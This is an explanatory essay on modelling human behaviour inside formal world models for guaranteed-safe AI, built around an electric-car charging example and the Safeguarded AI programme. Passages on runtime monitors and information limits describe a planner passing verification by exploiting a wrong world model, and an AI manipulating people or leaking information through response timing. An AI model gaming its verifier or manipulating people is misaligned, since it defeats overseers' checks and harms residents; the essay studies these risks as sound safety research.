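# Representing people inside formal world models for safety verification

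## What a safety proof needs to know about people

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee about the harm it can do. In the strictest version, the system may carry out a plan only after a separate program has proved, within a mathematical model of the world, that the plan keeps the probability of harm below an agreed limit. Such a proof is harder when the system operates around people, because drivers, patients and electricity customers act in ways that no engineer specified. They are also the people the guarantee should protect.

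### A charging schedule for one district

Suppose an AI system plans the overnight charging of a district's electric cars. Each driver enters a departure time and the charge the battery needs by then, and the system decides when each car charges. The weak point is the local transformer, the last piece of equipment before the houses, which often serves fewer than a dozen homes. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) puts an ordinary household's demand at roughly 0.5 to 5 kilowatts over a day, and a home charger's at 5 to 12. A few cars charging together can overload the transformer, and frequent overloading can make it fail. Before the schedule runs, someone has to show that it will not cut off power to homes.

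To show this, an engineer needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the schedule affects the district. The model would include the charge in each battery, the demand of each house and the load on the transformer, with rules for how these change from hour to hour as the chargers follow the schedule and the residents go about their evening. The engineer also needs a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the model's variables. It might require that the probability of any home in the district losing power tonight be at most one in a million. A verifier then takes the schedule, the model and the specification, and either proves that the schedule complies or computes an upper bound on the probability that it does not. If the bound is above one in a million, the schedule does not run.

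A proof about the scheduling program alone, without a world model, cannot establish what happens to the residents. The program takes departure times, battery levels and the transformer's rating, and produces a table of charging powers. An engineer could prove that, for every possible input, the powers in the table never add up to more than the capacity left over for cars. The theorem would be correct, but it would describe only the program's inputs and outputs, which do not include the residents, the ovens or the transformer itself. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, whereas safety usually concerns the relation between inputs and outcomes.

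The Alberta experiment illustrates how far outcomes can differ from outputs. Bailey and colleagues randomly divided 202 cars into a group with centrally managed charging, a group rewarded for charging in off-peak hours, and a control group. While the cars stayed connected, managed charging cut overloads in the evening peak by about two thirds and created no new ones at night. But 20 of the 70 cars in that group left before the end, nine of them because password errors had broken the link between the car and the scheduling app. A theorem about the table of powers would still hold for those nine cars, even though they no longer received the table.

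Drivers in the off-peak group moved their charging into the cheap hours, as the designers wanted, but many chose the same hours, and the overload in those hours rose by 133 per cent. A world model for a pricing plan therefore has to include how customers respond to the prices and how their responses coincide. These overloads occurred on "virtual transformers", groups of ten cars that the researchers treated as neighbours, so no real equipment was at risk. An overload does not necessarily cause an outage, since a transformer can carry up to twice its rated load for short periods. The model therefore also has to include how overloads lead to outages.

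### What the definition demands

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of seventeen researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, define a guaranteed-safe AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce. (The UK's Safeguarded AI programme works from the same three components.) They attach three conditions:

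- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which collective deliberation should ideally determine.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This may be a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or an assurance that holds in the limit of more computation.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates them conservatively.

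The condition on the world model is the most demanding one when people are involved. The model must cover the environment as well as the AI system, so it has to account for a neighbour who switches on an electric heater. How much it must cover depends on the specification. If the specification mentions only power cuts, the definition does not require modelling the nurse who finds her car uncharged before an early shift.

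Formally, a world model is a function *m* : *S* × *A* → *P*(Δ(*O* × *S*)). It takes the current state of the world and an action of the AI system, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes and which state comes next. A single distribution would require exact probabilities for every human action. Nobody knows these, so the model returns a set, which lets the modeller leave them uncertain.

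A safety proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions are true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions". Better automated theorem proving makes verification easier, but it does not make those assumptions more likely to be true.

"World model" also, and more commonly, refers to the internal representation that a robot or driving system learns in order to predict its surroundings. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that such models are good at prediction but typically do not include operational assumptions, admissible behaviour or bounds on uncertainty. A safety proof needs a statement of what drivers might do, which a learned model may not provide even if it forecasts very well what they usually do at six in the evening.

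### Acting, responding, being harmed

People have three roles in a world model. The first is to act, as when drivers plug in, leave early or override the schedule, grid operators switch lines, or consumers react to prices. The human-behaviour model covers these actions by specifying what people may do and, if data are available, with what probability.

People's bodies also respond in ways they don't decide. A modeller has to describe a patient's blood pressure after a dose of a drug much as an engineer describes the heating of a transformer, except that the response varies from patient to patient and the modeller has no design specifications to work from. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss world models derived from fundamental physical laws, but acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to infer from data because they can't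 deduce them from those laws.

Safety specifications exist because people can be harmed. Definitions of harm are disputed, but under any of them the model must contain a variable that represents the harm. Many engineering models have no such variable. For example, the simulator EV2Gym, described in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026), adds up the demand of all cars on a transformer. If the total exceeds the transformer's rating, the simulator records an overload and the cars keep charging. This is a sensible way to compare charging strategies, but the simulator never models a home losing power, so nobody could use its variables to state the requirement "no resident loses power."

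One person may fill all three roles. For example, a resident might own an electric car and use a dialysis machine at home. She overrides the schedule because she needs the car, and her charger helps overload the transformer. The power fails, the dialysis machine stops, and her body reacts to the missed treatment. A model that includes her only as a source of electrical load could predict the overload exactly and still omit her injury.

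### Probability, nondeterminism and over-approximation

A modeller who does not know what will happen next can assign probabilities to the possibilities, or can list them without probabilities and require the proof to hold for each one. Computer scientists call the second approach nondeterminism. In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require a charge point to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts, and allow the owner to cancel the delay. The charger's software chooses the delay, so a modeller can take its probability distribution from the design. The design does not show how likely the owner is to cancel, so unless someone has good data on cancellations, the proof has to hold whether or not she does.

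The Markov decision process is the standard formalism for combining free choice and chance. In each state, someone chooses an available action, with no probability attached to the choice, and chance then selects the next state from that action's probability distribution. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), a robot that chooses to go east moves east with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. There the robot's controller makes the free choices, and the presence of humans is one source of chance. In a proof about a finished plan, people can make the free choices instead, because the plan already fixes the controller's moves.

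Verification tools can compute the minimum and maximum probability of an event over all ways of resolving the free choices, as *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) sets out. For the district, the maximum is the figure that counts. Write π for the plan, *B* for the behaviour set (the human behaviours over which the guarantee must hold) and ε for the agreed limit. The verifier then has to establish

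max over *b* in *B* of Pr(some home loses power | π, *b*) ≤ ε.

This treats the residents as if they were opponents. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) gives two reasons for using nondeterminism, an adversarial environment and missing information. With residents, the reason is nearly always missing information. The proof doesn't assume that residents coordinate to harm the transformer, but it still holds if their choices on some evening happen to have the same effect.

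The two treatments serve different purposes. *Reconciling Rationality and Stochasticity* (2016) gives the example of an employee planning a journey to work. Modelling traffic and weather as chance lets her find the route that is quickest on average, while modelling them as an opponent gives her an arrival time she can promise her employer, though probably a later one. The two treatments can also be combined. The behaviour set of Dalrymple and colleagues may contain random behaviours, such as "each driver overrides with some fixed probability between 0 and 5 per cent". The verification tool Storm, covered in the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), supports a related kind of model in which the modeller gives probabilities only as intervals.

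Dalrymple and colleagues turn to nondeterminism because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. They remark that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. A list of permitted behaviours stays readable because it doesn't have to predict which of them will occur, but it must include everything that can really happen. A model that allows all of this, and possibly more, is called a sound over-approximation. For example, a driver might leave at about 7.05 on most days and never before 6.00. A model that lets her leave at any time from 6.00 onwards is sound, and a proof over all those departures covers her real one. A model that fixes her departure at 7.05 is closer to the truth on most mornings but is unsound, because the proof no longer applies on the morning she leaves at 6.30.

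It is easy to make a behaviour set sound by allowing too much, but the guarantee can then be vacuous, meaning that it is too weak to be useful or that only inaction can meet it. If the set lets all ten households on a transformer override at once, their chargers draw at least 50 kilowatts, about twice the highest rating in the Alberta experiment, and no schedule can pass unless the operator removes the override button.

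### Monitors and backup controllers

Even a careful behaviour set may turn out to be wrong once the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a runtime monitor, which checks during operation that observations still fit the world model, and a backup controller, which is simpler and more cautious and takes over when they do not. Switching the AI system off is not always enough, as in their example of a self-driving car in motion.

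Control engineers have long used this arrangement, which they call the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) illustrates it with Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. The monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to violate a safety limit, and the backup is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre. Some engineers verify the monitor and the backup thoroughly in advance. Others leave the backup unverified and have the system compute safe trajectories while it runs, so that it can always revert to the latest one.

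Car charging in Germany has something close to both parts. Rules from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), allow a network operator that sees acute overloading in real-time measurements to throttle chargers and heat pumps to 4.2 kilowatts each for as long as the overload lasts. The operator may not switch them off, and ordinary household supply is unaffected. The backup works regardless of why drivers are charging, so the modeller can leave out much of their psychology. It still depends on an assumption about how many people own such devices. Ten cars throttled to 4.2 kilowatts draw 42 kilowatts on top of the household load, so the regulator expects operators who throttle repeatedly to plan for larger networks.

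A monitor can compare only what somebody measures. According to *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility* (2026), research on AI charging coordinators commonly assumes full visibility of the grid, but real network operators share only partial, privacy-preserving indicators. A backup protects only what its designers considered. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing safety filters for vehicles mostly guard against collisions and similar dangers, and do not check whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. In the district, a backup could similarly protect the transformer but leave a driver with an empty battery.

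### Two questions for any such proof

Even if the proof is correct and the software runs as designed, the residents' safety depends on whether real people stay inside the behaviour set and whether the model contains the harms that matter. No verifier can establish either from inside the model.

The charging trials give grounds for caution about predicting behaviour. In Alberta, drivers used the "Charge Now" button in 44 of 5,743 managed sessions, or between 0.1 and 0.2 overrides per car per month. *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (Ramakrishnan, Hagerty and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial in Washington State in which 58 drivers averaged 2.3 overridden sessions a month, more than ten times as many. An Alberta driver who overrode lost that day's reward, while the Washington drivers received 10 dollars a month for keeping to three overrides or fewer,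 and their average was just under that limit. Both samples are small, and a charging-software vendor commissioned the Washington study. Still, a modeller who had assumed that the Alberta rate applied to drivers in general would have been badly wrong in Washington.

The AI system itself may also change how people behave. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, which would invalidate a safety record from before the change. They also show how to discount a guarantee for this kind of uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over *n* steps. With an error probability of 0.1 per cent per hour, that gives 97.6 per cent for a day and about 49 per cent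 for a month of 30 days, which is a good argument for short plans and frequent re-verification. The formula needs a value for ε, which nobody has for human behaviour.

Harms missing from the model are harder to notice, because a monitor raises no alarm about a quantity that the model does not contain. The Washington study reports that 100 per cent of cars reached their target charge, among those that "plugged in with sufficient time to charge". That figure excludes drivers who came home late and needed the car early. Enlarging the behaviour set would not correct the omission, because a proof that covered every conceivable act of every resident could still concern only transformer load. Such a proof would leave out the harm to someone who had to drive to hospital at midnight with the battery at 20 per cent.

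## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals and programmes say about people

Researchers who propose guaranteed-safe AI have written far more about proofs than about the people those proofs must cover. Dalrymple and colleagues devote one paragraph of their discussion of world models to human behaviour. They recommend nondeterminism because they doubt that a model of people can be both readable and highly accurate. According to a footnote, the world model gives a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the specification must hold for every combination of them. Five possible behaviours for each of ten households make almost ten million combinations, although a verifier need not check them one at a time.

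They do not explain what evidence would show that such a list is complete. The closest they come is ranking world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

### Six levels of world model

- **Level 0:** There is no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way engineers built the system.
- **Level 1:** A trained black-box simulator serves as the world model.
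- **Level 2:** A machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that humans have made, such as those in the scientific literature.
- **Level 3:** The world model consists of one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited.
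- **Level 4:** Someone has formally verified that the models are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- **Level 5:** There is again no world model, this time because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Level 5 suits properties that do not depend on the surroundings, such as a program never dividing by zero. Level 4 might suit the heating of a transformer. Neither helps much with modelling the residents, since nobody can derive from physics what a driver will do in the evening. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that engineers may be unable to write accurate enough models by hand where an AI system deals directly with human users or the world economy. They expect machine learning to help produce these models, for example by having language models write probabilistic programs that experts can read, which places models of people at Level 2 or 3.

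A single system may mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating sensors at Level 5 and accepting something weaker for social phenomena. The district's engineers could likewise combine a model of the transformer derived from physics with an audited assumption about how many households override the schedule. This is sensible, but a proof that uses both parts is only as reliable as the weaker one. If the assumption about overrides comes from a trial with 70 cars, even a perfect thermal model does not make that assumption more reliable.

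Their recommended list of human behaviours has no obvious place on this scale, because Levels 2 and 3 consist of probabilistic models. If experts have audited the list, it resembles Level 3. If it allows anything a person could physically do, it is close to Level 5, and the guarantee will probably be vacuous. Most of the difficulty lies in between, where someone has to decide which behaviours to leave out.

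Some critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. Applied to people, this argument suggests only that an accurate predictor of human behaviour can exist, perhaps as an enormous neural network. But their method needs a predictor that auditors can read, and they have doubts about whether that is possible.

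The specification can also bring people into the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention defining harm by how a group of wise humans would judge an outcome, which would put imaginary judges into the model. They also discuss learning people's preferences from their behaviour. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and an AI system play a game with a shared goal that only the human knows, and the AI has to infer the goal from her behaviour. A guarantee that the AI benefits her then depends on an assumption about how her behaviour reflects her preferences. A behaviour set cannot supply that assumption, because it can allow a driver to unplug at 6.30 without indicating whether she wanted to leave early or had given up on the charger.

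### What the worked examples include

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, each with a specification and a world model. The self-driving car application represents people most fully. Its world model includes the behaviour of other road users and models of humans with their preferences and objectives. Most of these models would be probabilistic, with some parts learned from data and others written by experts. The car's backup system has its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings.

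The household robot has a more demanding specification but a less detailed world model. The robot must bring people things, move safely around them, adapt to their special needs and ensure that they come to no harm. The model includes the layouts of homes, the robot's tasks and the constraints on it, but not the residents. A verifier using this model could prove that the robot stays within its speed limit in every kind of kitchen, but could not account for a person stepping backwards into its path.

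In the medical example, the world model describes the human body and the environmental causes of disease. This covers how a patient's body responds to a treatment but not how she or her doctor behaves. She may stop taking the tablets when she feels better, or leave out a symptom that embarrasses her, and her doctor may accept a recommendation without reading it. The specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment, but a treatment's effectiveness depends partly on whether the patient takes it.

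The omissions show how easily a model can omit people when the specification mentions them only as beneficiaries. Because these sketches are half a page or less, they don't show that the method cannot handle patients or residents.

The example about translating computer code treats people differently. Its world model includes a threat model, which is a behaviour set stating what an attacker can and cannot do. Security engineers fix the attacker's means and require the proof to hold against every use of them, rather than trying to predict which attack someone will choose. There is no equally settled list of what a patient can do.

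### Why audit a model if the planner already knows people?

The verifier's description of how people behave is cruder than what an AI system has learned from human writing, but others can check it in ways they could not check a regularity encoded in a neural network's weights. Suppose the world model assumes that at most two of ten households override the schedule on any night. The network operator can compare this with its logs, a resident can object that three of her neighbours work night shifts, and a runtime monitor can raise an alarm at the third override.

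Dalrymple and colleagues make this argument for public oversight in general. In other safety-critical industries, developers have to state the assumptions behind their risk figures, and regulators and the public can challenge them. The work involved also decreases over time, because engineers can reuse the world model to check the plans of the next AI system.

But auditing the model does not limit the planner's information. A planner might have learned from its training text that people override when they find a half-empty battery before a weekend. To save money, it leaves five cars half-charged on a Friday. The verifier approves the plan because the model assumes at most two overrides under any schedule. That evening, five drivers override. This can happen without the planner intending it, because optimisation favours plans that score well in the model, including those that score well because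 the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the same effect in specifications, where a proxy for harm may track real harm closely until a strong optimiser is applied to it.

A planner can also influence people through what they read. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach is meant partly for AI systems that might be unsafe to talk to because they could model and exploit human psychology. She proposes limiting how much information such a system can convey. If a proof shows that a solution is the only correct one, the system can either supply it or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, engineers could instead cap the information contained in the choice among solutions. A charging problem normally has many acceptable schedules, so the engineers would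 need a fixed rule for choosing between them, such as the cheapest schedule with ties broken by house number.

If language models help write the world model, human text may shape it too. The planner and the world model could then share a mistaken assumption about, for example, how older drivers behave, and the verifier would find no conflict between them. Ammann opposes fully automating world modelling because it would expose the model to an AI system's mistakes or misalignment. She wants narrow AI assistants and models that humans can audit. This helps with errors that auditors can recognise, but is less useful when the auditors share the mistaken assumption.

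### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put the approach into practice since mid-2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan. ARIA would fund a language in which experts could write world models and check proofs, AI systems fine-tuned to help write the models and find the proofs, and demonstrations in industry. Dalrymple argued that models from different fields should connect, and gave the example of a lockdown, which changes demand on the power grid. Human behaviour connects the two models in that case, because people who stay at home use electricity for cooking, heating and charging at different hours.

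His criteria for early applications favour fields where people matter little or behave regularly:

- The science should be settled and the phenomenon measurable, so that the difficulty comes from having many moving parts.
- Small differences in the starting conditions should not swamp the prediction.
- The data should be free of systemic bias, with no reason to expect language models to introduce any, or the team should have a plan for dealing with it.

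According to a footnote to the list, even fully transparent models in areas such as crime or social outcomes can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice, through their structure as well as their parameters. An auditor can therefore read every line of a model of reoffending and still miss that it uses rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, and that police arrest some groups more readily than others.

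Balancing a power grid meets these criteria reasonably well. Other candidates on Dalrymple's list look harder, including robots in human environments and epidemics under various interventions. The course of an epidemic during a lockdown depends on how many people comply and for how long, which epidemiologists cannot measure beforehand. Clinical trials fall somewhere in between, because their records are good but volunteers drop out, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. For safety, Dalrymple proposed a specification that compares injuries with those that would have happened had the AI done nothing.

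In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning strand and widened the toolkit to cover software and hardware verification. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he had expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme had meant to train would arrive without its help. His leading candidate for a first proof of concept was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

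Ammann, by then the programme's director, published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that the change moved £18 million from machine learning to the toolkit. The applications now begin with cybersecurity, with energy, transport, supply chains and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. A longer list of possible applications includes robots in human environments and hospital triage. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time for work in these fields.

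Dalrymple gave speed as a reason for this order, since information technology offers quicker feedback and AI is making cyberattacks more urgent. The order is not an admission that people proved too hard to model, but it does postpone most of that difficulty. A proof about a firewall can cover every message an attacker might send without any account of the attacker's motives. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, writes in a comment on Ammann's reply to critics that a proof about the software is enough if adversaries can attack only through the designed digital channels, but that physical attacks require a model of the device. Neither the proof nor the device model covers an employee who reads out a password over the telephone.

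Ammann does not explain how to model human behaviour. The planned modelling language would support both probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can put probabilities on, so an engineer could use it to write down a behaviour set. Whoever builds the application would have to decide what belongs in the set for drivers or nurses. For epidemiology and macroeconomics, where human behaviour drives much of what happens, she suggests the goal of verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency. A consistent epidemic model does not contradict itself or the evidence entered into it. This is useful to a health ministry but is a much weaker guarantee than a bound on the number of deaths.

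People appear in the 2026 thesis mostly as users, auditors and affected citizens. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must then examine carefully. She wants tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and procedures for affected people to deliberate about acceptable risk. Both could improve a human-behaviour model. Residents know why they press the override button, so an engineer who asks them may learn of behaviours that no log contains.

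### The dispute over bodies and minds

Ammann was replying mainly to an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson argues that proofs can apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and that a useful model would also need detailed data on its starting state. He considers both the modelling and the data collection hopeless for human beings. He claims that one would have to simulate an entire body at the molecular level to know whether a new virus is dangerous. He also does not expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform anyone, because such a proof would have to cover how readers interpret an answer and whom they pass it on to.

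Ammann answers that a model has to be sound but need not be exact. For example, a model can correctly bound a machine's temperature below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature, and a proof may need only that bound. The starting state need not be known exactly either, since one can show that a variable stays below a limit without knowing where every molecule is.

Ammann applies this to the virus. To guarantee that it cannot infect a human, one would check every protein the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. Each check concerns a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. Because the method over-approximates, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the wider defence system she builds on this idea is beyond current capabilities. The method also covers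 only infection, and a DNA sequence can code for a toxin without infecting anybody. Still, it is an answer to Dickson's claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough.

Omohundro offers a simpler solution in his comment. He says that in the proposal he wrote with Max Tegmark, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. A machine would not have to work out which sequences are safe. The world model can then leave out the human body, because the method relies on the board's judgement instead. This works where a short list of permitted actions is enough, which is rarely the case for a car in traffic.

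Dickson also says the movement hopes to guarantee failure rates of 0 per cent. Martinez Suñe objects that the 2024 paper allows specifications that include probabilities of harm and does not depend on a zero failure rate. This is correct, and it matters for people because a system could hardly ever be shown to meet a zero-risk specification when people are present.

Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and says he likes formal verification. In his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality, which is partly unknown. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls it "risible" to claim that sound over-approximations can be non-vacuous. He also complains that advocates cite closed,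 well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it matters.

Ammann's distinction between soundness and exactness does not settle this objection. An engineer can use the heater's power and the metal's properties to show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, but no comparable derivation shows that at most two households in ten will override. One can observe that more than two never have, or set the limit at ten, which is certainly sound but probably useless. Ammann also points to the runtime monitor and its backup controller. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is too strong, because the guarantee was always conditional on the model, and a monitor tests whether the model holds. But the more often people behave in ways the model does not allow,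 the more their safety depends on the backup controller and the less it depends on the original proof.

Another commenter, who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds, asked how one would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that an AI will not exploit it. A further commenter, building on Ammann's one-bit channel, suggested assuming that people are safe from any manipulation that uses fewer than *N* bits of information. The idea has the right form because it limits what reaches a person without requiring a model of her mind. But the commenter admits that nobody knows a good value for *N*, that the value probably differs between a minute and a year, and that an AI system could leak extra information through the time it takes to answer. Even one-bit answers add up, since twenty of them can distinguish about a million messages.

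Ammann concedes that the approach is less suitable for problems that depend on the actions of individual people, where nothing like the law of large numbers evens out their behaviour. She thinks electrical grids and supply chains are a better fit. Averages are dependable for a national grid, but much less so for the transformer in one street. If each household independently overrides the schedule with a probability of 5 per cent, three or more in a group of ten will do so about one night in 87. Among a million households, the share that overrides will almost always be between 4.9 and 5.1 per cent.

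The calculation assumes that households decide independently, and the crowding in Alberta's low-price hours shows how a shared incentive violates that assumption. Averaging over many households evens out individual differences, but not the effects of a football final, a cold snap or a price signal that influences them all at once. An AI system that sends a million households the same price creates this kind of shared influence on their decisions.

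### Learning a distribution over theories

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a different way to handle uncertainty about the world, which Dalrymple and colleagues include among their methods for building world models. Many machine-learning systems are confidently wrong in new situations because they settle on one explanation of their data. Bengio's cautious "scientist AI" would instead learn a probability distribution *P*(*T* | *D*) over theories *T* of how the world works, given the data *D*, and base its risk estimates on all these theories. Exact calculation is usually intractable, so a neural network would learn to draw theories approximately in proportion to their probability. More training should bring the approximation closer to the correct distribution.

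The charging trials show what this could add to a human-behaviour model. One theory is that drivers seldom want to override a schedule, and another is that they override whenever they lose nothing by it. Alberta's drivers lost a reward when they overrode, so the two theories are hard to distinguish from the Alberta data alone. A system that kept both would have allowed for the possibility that drivers might override far more often if given some free overrides, as in Washington State. Suppose a plan causes a power cut with a probability of 0.01 per cent under the first theory and 2 per cent under the second. Even if the second theory has only a one-in-ten chance of being true, the overall risk is about 0.2 per cent, some twenty times the risk under the first theory alone.

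A distribution over theories can be updated as evidence accumulates, whereas a behaviour set treats every listed behaviour the same regardless of the evidence. However, using a distribution gives up some certainty. Ammann ranks guarantees that hold only in the limit of more computation below proven bounds, because at any given moment the search may have missed an important possibility. With people, that could be a motive missing from all the sampled theories. More computation brings the system closer to the right conclusions from its data, but it does not provide data on how people will behave once the AI system has changed their circumstances.

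Dalrymple and colleagues would encourage theories that a machine can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, so that people can inspect them. This might ease the conflict between readability and accuracy, because many simple theories together can predict better than any one of them. An auditor could read any single theory of why drivers override, but the guarantee would depend on thousands of theories and on the weight the network gives each.

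## Theory: bounding what people might do

A plan can look acceptable when its risk is averaged over many theories of human behaviour and still be dangerous under the theory that happens to be true. The worst-case guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend rules this out. Write *H* for the behaviour set and δ for the agreed limit on the probability of harm. For a plan π, the verifier must show that

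Pr(harm | π, *h*) ≤ δ for every *h* in *H*.

A behaviour in this sense is a complete rule for what everyone does in each situation. If the plan passes under the rule that makes harm most likely, it passes under all the others.

Whether a plan passes depends heavily on how the modeller describes *H*. Suppose a hundred homes on a European street share a transformer with 300 kilowatts to spare for cars, and each home has a 7-kilowatt charger. Forty-two cars charging at once draw 294 kilowatts and 43 draw 301, so the 43rd car overloads the transformer. For simplicity, harm here means an overload at nine in the evening.

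### Four descriptions of one street

| Description | What it assumes about the residents | Highest chance of overload |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | The same 30 homes charge at nine | 0 |
| One probability distribution | Each home charges with probability 0.3, independently of the others | about 0.4% |
| Set of distributions | Each home charges independently, with some probability between 0.2 and 0.4 | about 30% |
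| Pure nondeterminism | Any home may charge | 100% |

The script is the easiest to verify, since 30 cars draw only 210 kilowatts. But the proof no longer applies once a 31st driver plugs in, even though the transformer could supply twelve more cars.

With a single distribution, the chance that 43 or more of the hundred households charge at once is 0.4 per cent. This low figure depends heavily on households charging independently. Suppose the modeller knows only that each home charges on 30 per cent of evenings, and not how often those evenings coincide. Since an average of 30 cars charge each evening, 43 or more can charge on at most 30/43 of evenings, or about 70 per cent. The street would reach that limit if exactly 43 homes, chosen at random each time, charged on those evenings and none charged on the rest.

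For the set of distributions, an overload becomes more likely as any household's probability rises, so the worst case sets every household's probability to 0.4. Setting them all to 0.2 gives a chance of overload below one in a million. Statisticians call a set of distributions a credal set, and reasoning with the resulting range of probabilities "imprecise probability".

The interval also covers some coincidences. If a football match moves every household's probability to 0.4 on the same evening, the risk is 30 per cent, which the bound includes. The interval does not cover a match that moves them all to 0.6. To meet a limit of one in a million, the modeller would have to show that each household's probability never rises above about 0.21.

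Under pure nondeterminism the load can reach 700 kilowatts, and no upper bound below 100 per cent can be proved for the probability of overload. Only a physical restriction helps, such as hardware that holds each charger to 3 kilowatts, so that all hundred together draw exactly 300. Charging then takes longer. In the Alberta trial of Bailey and colleagues, cars took on about 22 kilowatt-hours on a day when they charged at home, which needs a little over three hours at 7 kilowatts and more than seven at 3. German network operators may throttle chargers to 4.2 kilowatts, but that cap would be too high here, because 72 cars charging at that power draw 302 kilowatts.

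A modeller could also just assume that at most 42 homes ever charge at once. The proof would then take one line, but the residents' safety would depend entirely on whether the assumption is true.

### Working backwards from the overload

The table describes a single moment. Over an evening, people act repeatedly and can react to what has already happened, so the verifier needs a Markov decision process in which the residents make the free choices. The verifier starts at the end of the evening and works backwards.

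Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the highest probability of an overload within *k* steps, starting from state *s*. With no steps left, *V*₀(*s*) is 1 if the transformer is already overloaded and 0 otherwise. An overloaded state keeps the value 1 throughout. For every other state, the verifier computes

*V*ₖ₊₁(*s*) = max over choices *c* of Σ Pr(*s*′ | *s*, π, *c*) · *V*ₖ(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. For each choice open to the residents, the formula averages the danger of the states that might follow, and then it keeps the worst choice.

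Suppose that 41 cars are charging, two half-hour steps remain, and nobody unplugs. In each step one of two things happens, and nobody knows how likely either is. Neighbours may come home one at a time, so that one more car joins with probability 0.6. Or a family with two cars may be due back, so that two more join with probability 0.2. The verifier fills in this table from left to right:

| Cars charging | No steps left | One step left | Two steps left |
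|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 43 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 41 cars and one step left, only the family can cause an overload, so the value is 0.2. With 42 cars, one neighbour can cause it, so the value is 0.6. With 41 cars and two steps left, starting with the neighbours gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, while starting with the family gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

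In the worst case, the neighbours come first. If one of them plugs in, more neighbours follow, and if none does, the family comes. An engineer who tested only fixed sequences, such as neighbours in both steps or the family in both, would never find a risk above 0.36. The backward calculation gives 0.44 because it lets the second choice depend on how the first turned out. This matters because people also base their next choice on what has already happened.

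The calculation takes little compute if the model has few states. A model that records separately whether each of a hundred homes is charging has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. If the homes are interchangeable, the model can record only how many are charging, which takes 101 states. That count is no longer enough if the specification refers to a particular resident, such as one with a dialysis machine, because the model must then track her home separately.

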